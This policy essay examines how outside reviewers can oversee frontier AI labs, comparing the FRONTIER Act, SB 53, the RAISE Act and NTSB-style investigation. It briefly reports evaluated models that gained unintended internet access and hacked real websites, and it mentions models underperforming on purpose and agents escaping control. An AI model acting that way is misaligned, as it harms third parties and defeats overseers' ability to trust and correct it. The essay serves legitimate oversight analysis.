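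A lab also can't show reviewers problems it hasn't noticed. thezvi cites an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only in a retrospective review, after the events at OpenAI. Before then, a reviewer who relied on Anthropic's own list of incidents would have missed it.

A trusted adviser can get more access than this suggests. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of GPT-5, and gave biology and cybersecurity testers versions with fewer safeguards. Some organisations could read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal whether a model is underperforming on purpose. But by default OpenAI offers only what it intends to make public or put into use, and it decides when a safety question needs more access.

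### What advisers can do before a law exists

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Even if the SAFE AI Act, a House proposal, passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this delay the bill's biggest problem. The gpt-oss review took only weeks, while 18 months is enough time for about six releases at Anthropic's 2025 pace.

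Laws can also set categories that later stop making sense. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would let the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. If a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it, whereas METR could ask to test it, or test it without asking if anyone could download it.

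This is a good case for starting with advice, but it doesn't show that advice is enough. If a lab ignores a quick review, a rule that it obeys would achieve more, even if the rule is slower.

### What current law and the bills require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose, when they release a model, how much outsiders helped assess its catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside review, since companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models in most cases.

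None of these requires a lab to respond to an outside reviewer's recommendations. The European Commission can demand changes under the EU's AI Act, but those demands are a regulator's orders rather than recommendations.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who reviews | What the lab must do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Nobody outside, necessarily | Disclose outsiders' involvement |
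| RAISE Act | Signed, effective January 2027 | Nobody outside, necessarily | No duty to answer |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Independent evaluators, in most cases | No duty to answer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | External auditor | No dated commitment to answer |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Licensed private reviewer | Reply within 14 days |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent organisations | Get approval before release |
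| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside labs | Meet binding standards |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a duty to reply. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a reviewer licensed by the Commerce Department, who would report to the lab and the department at least every six months. The U.S. House of Representatives text then sets out these steps:

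- Within 14 days, the lab tells the reviewer what it has done, or will do, to carry out the recommended fixes.
- Within another 7 days, the reviewer gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab sends the department a summary of the findings, including that opinion.

A lab that failed to reply could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The exchange would fit easily into the 73 days between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the lab's deadline is much shorter than the 90 days the US Secretary of Transportation gets to answer the NTSB.

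The duty is weaker in other respects. The Secretary must give reasons for refusing a recommendation, but the bill doesn't expressly require the lab to say which fixes it refuses or why. The lab would have to publish the reviewer's report, with redactions, but not its own reply, so the public could read what the reviewer recommended without learning whether the lab agreed. The fixes would also remain recommendations, because the bill contains no general duty to carry them out.

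Representative Lori Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

The other two rely less on persuasion. The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, wants a system in which safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have worked on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. That draft would also override state AI laws.

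### Which design features the evidence supports

Replying publicly to recommendations by a deadline would take a lab little effort and would show outsiders which ones it had refused. The NTSB's experience with the FAA doesn't suggest that this would raise adoption much. The argument for it is transparency, whereas the current default is close to secrecy. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the company's confidential information includes the assessor's own work product, so an evaluator may need permission just to list its recommendations.

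A test of completion makes it harder for a lab to claim it has met a request after doing only a narrower version of it. But someone other than the lab has to apply the test, as Meta's handling of its research tool showed. The FRONTIER Act meets this requirement fairly well, because the reviewer judges the lab's answer and the Commerce Department could order another assessment to check the fixes.

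The evidence that an independent tracker raises adoption is weak, but without one nobody can calculate a rate at all.

The evidence is stronger for rights of access, at least as a way of finding out what a recipient has done. GAO has such rights and can confirm much more than the Oversight Board, which doesn't. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network chaired by the non-profit Transluce, published minimum conditions for outside evaluations in December 2025. In September 2026 it published an open letter, signed by more than 200 people, calling on labs to embed independent evaluators (Transluce's *Governance*). Labs can decline both the conditions and the request. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest labs to give licensed reviewers unredacted documents and access to staff and systems.

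Secure funding mainly affects how much an adviser dares to ask for, which adoption rates don't capture. The FRONTIER Act would leave the lab paying its own reviewer, but it contains a clever counterweight. A reviewer could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient fix. A timid reviewer would be risking its business. (The rule might also produce a lot of defensive recommendations, as fear of lawsuits does in medicine.)

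The case for protecting staff who speak to reviewers rests on common sense and one disputed episode, the dismissals at OpenAI. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the people they may tell. A lab could fill this gap itself by stating in writing before each review which staff may discuss which subjects.

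When a recipient dislikes the advice, the best-supported approach is to refer it to someone who can compel action, as with the 25-hour cockpit recorders. Under the FRONTIER Act, a reviewer who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A lab's refusal to track incidents properly would probably never meet that standard. A more useful rule would let reviewers refer any important recommendation that a lab had refused twice.

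### An accident investigator for AI

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations of the worst AI incidents, which is close to asking for an NTSB for AI. The US government tried something similar for hacking in 2022, when it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB but without the power to demand evidence. The board's 2024 report on a breach of Microsoft's email service made 25 recommendations, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company was acting on all 16 that applied to it.

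Microsoft's acceptance of the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations is encouraging, but it doesn't show which ones the company finished implementing. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. The dismissals suggest that an AI investigator would need its own statute and budget to survive a change of government.

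An investigator would also need records, and an AI lab that deleted its agents' logs would leave the same gap as the overwritten cockpit recording at San Francisco. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department could then order an outside assessment. But the lab would normally hire the reviewer, and the department's yearly report to Congress would give only anonymised totals. By contrast, the NTSB publishes a full account of each major accident so every operator can learn from it.

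The worst AI accident might leave no chance to learn, which is a good reason not to rely on an investigator alone. But an investigator on the NTSB model can also learn from near misses. Nobody died at San Francisco, and the near miss there still produced the recorder recommendations. Labs have already had enough near misses to occupy an investigator.

### The Oversight Board looks beyond Meta

According to AFP's *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*, the Oversight Board has offered its arrangement with Meta as "a framework for other platforms to follow" and promised to look more closely at AI. In July 2026 the Board published a study of leading AI models (Constantin 2026, *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*). *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell 2026) described the study as part of an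 attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta.

The campaign continued in the autumn. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Board member Suzanne Nossel drew on her experience on the Board to discuss what AI oversight would need. The Board then published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the people building AI. There is little public information about talks with particular companies, and no AI lab appears to have given the Board a role like the one it has at Meta.

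The Board knows more about speech than about biological weapons or AI agents escaping control, and its funding is uncertain after 2028, so it would be an odd choice as a lab's main safety adviser. It would be easier for METR or another evaluator to adopt the Board's methods. The evaluator could number its recommendations, state what would count as completing each one, and keep its own public tally, if the lab's contract allowed it.
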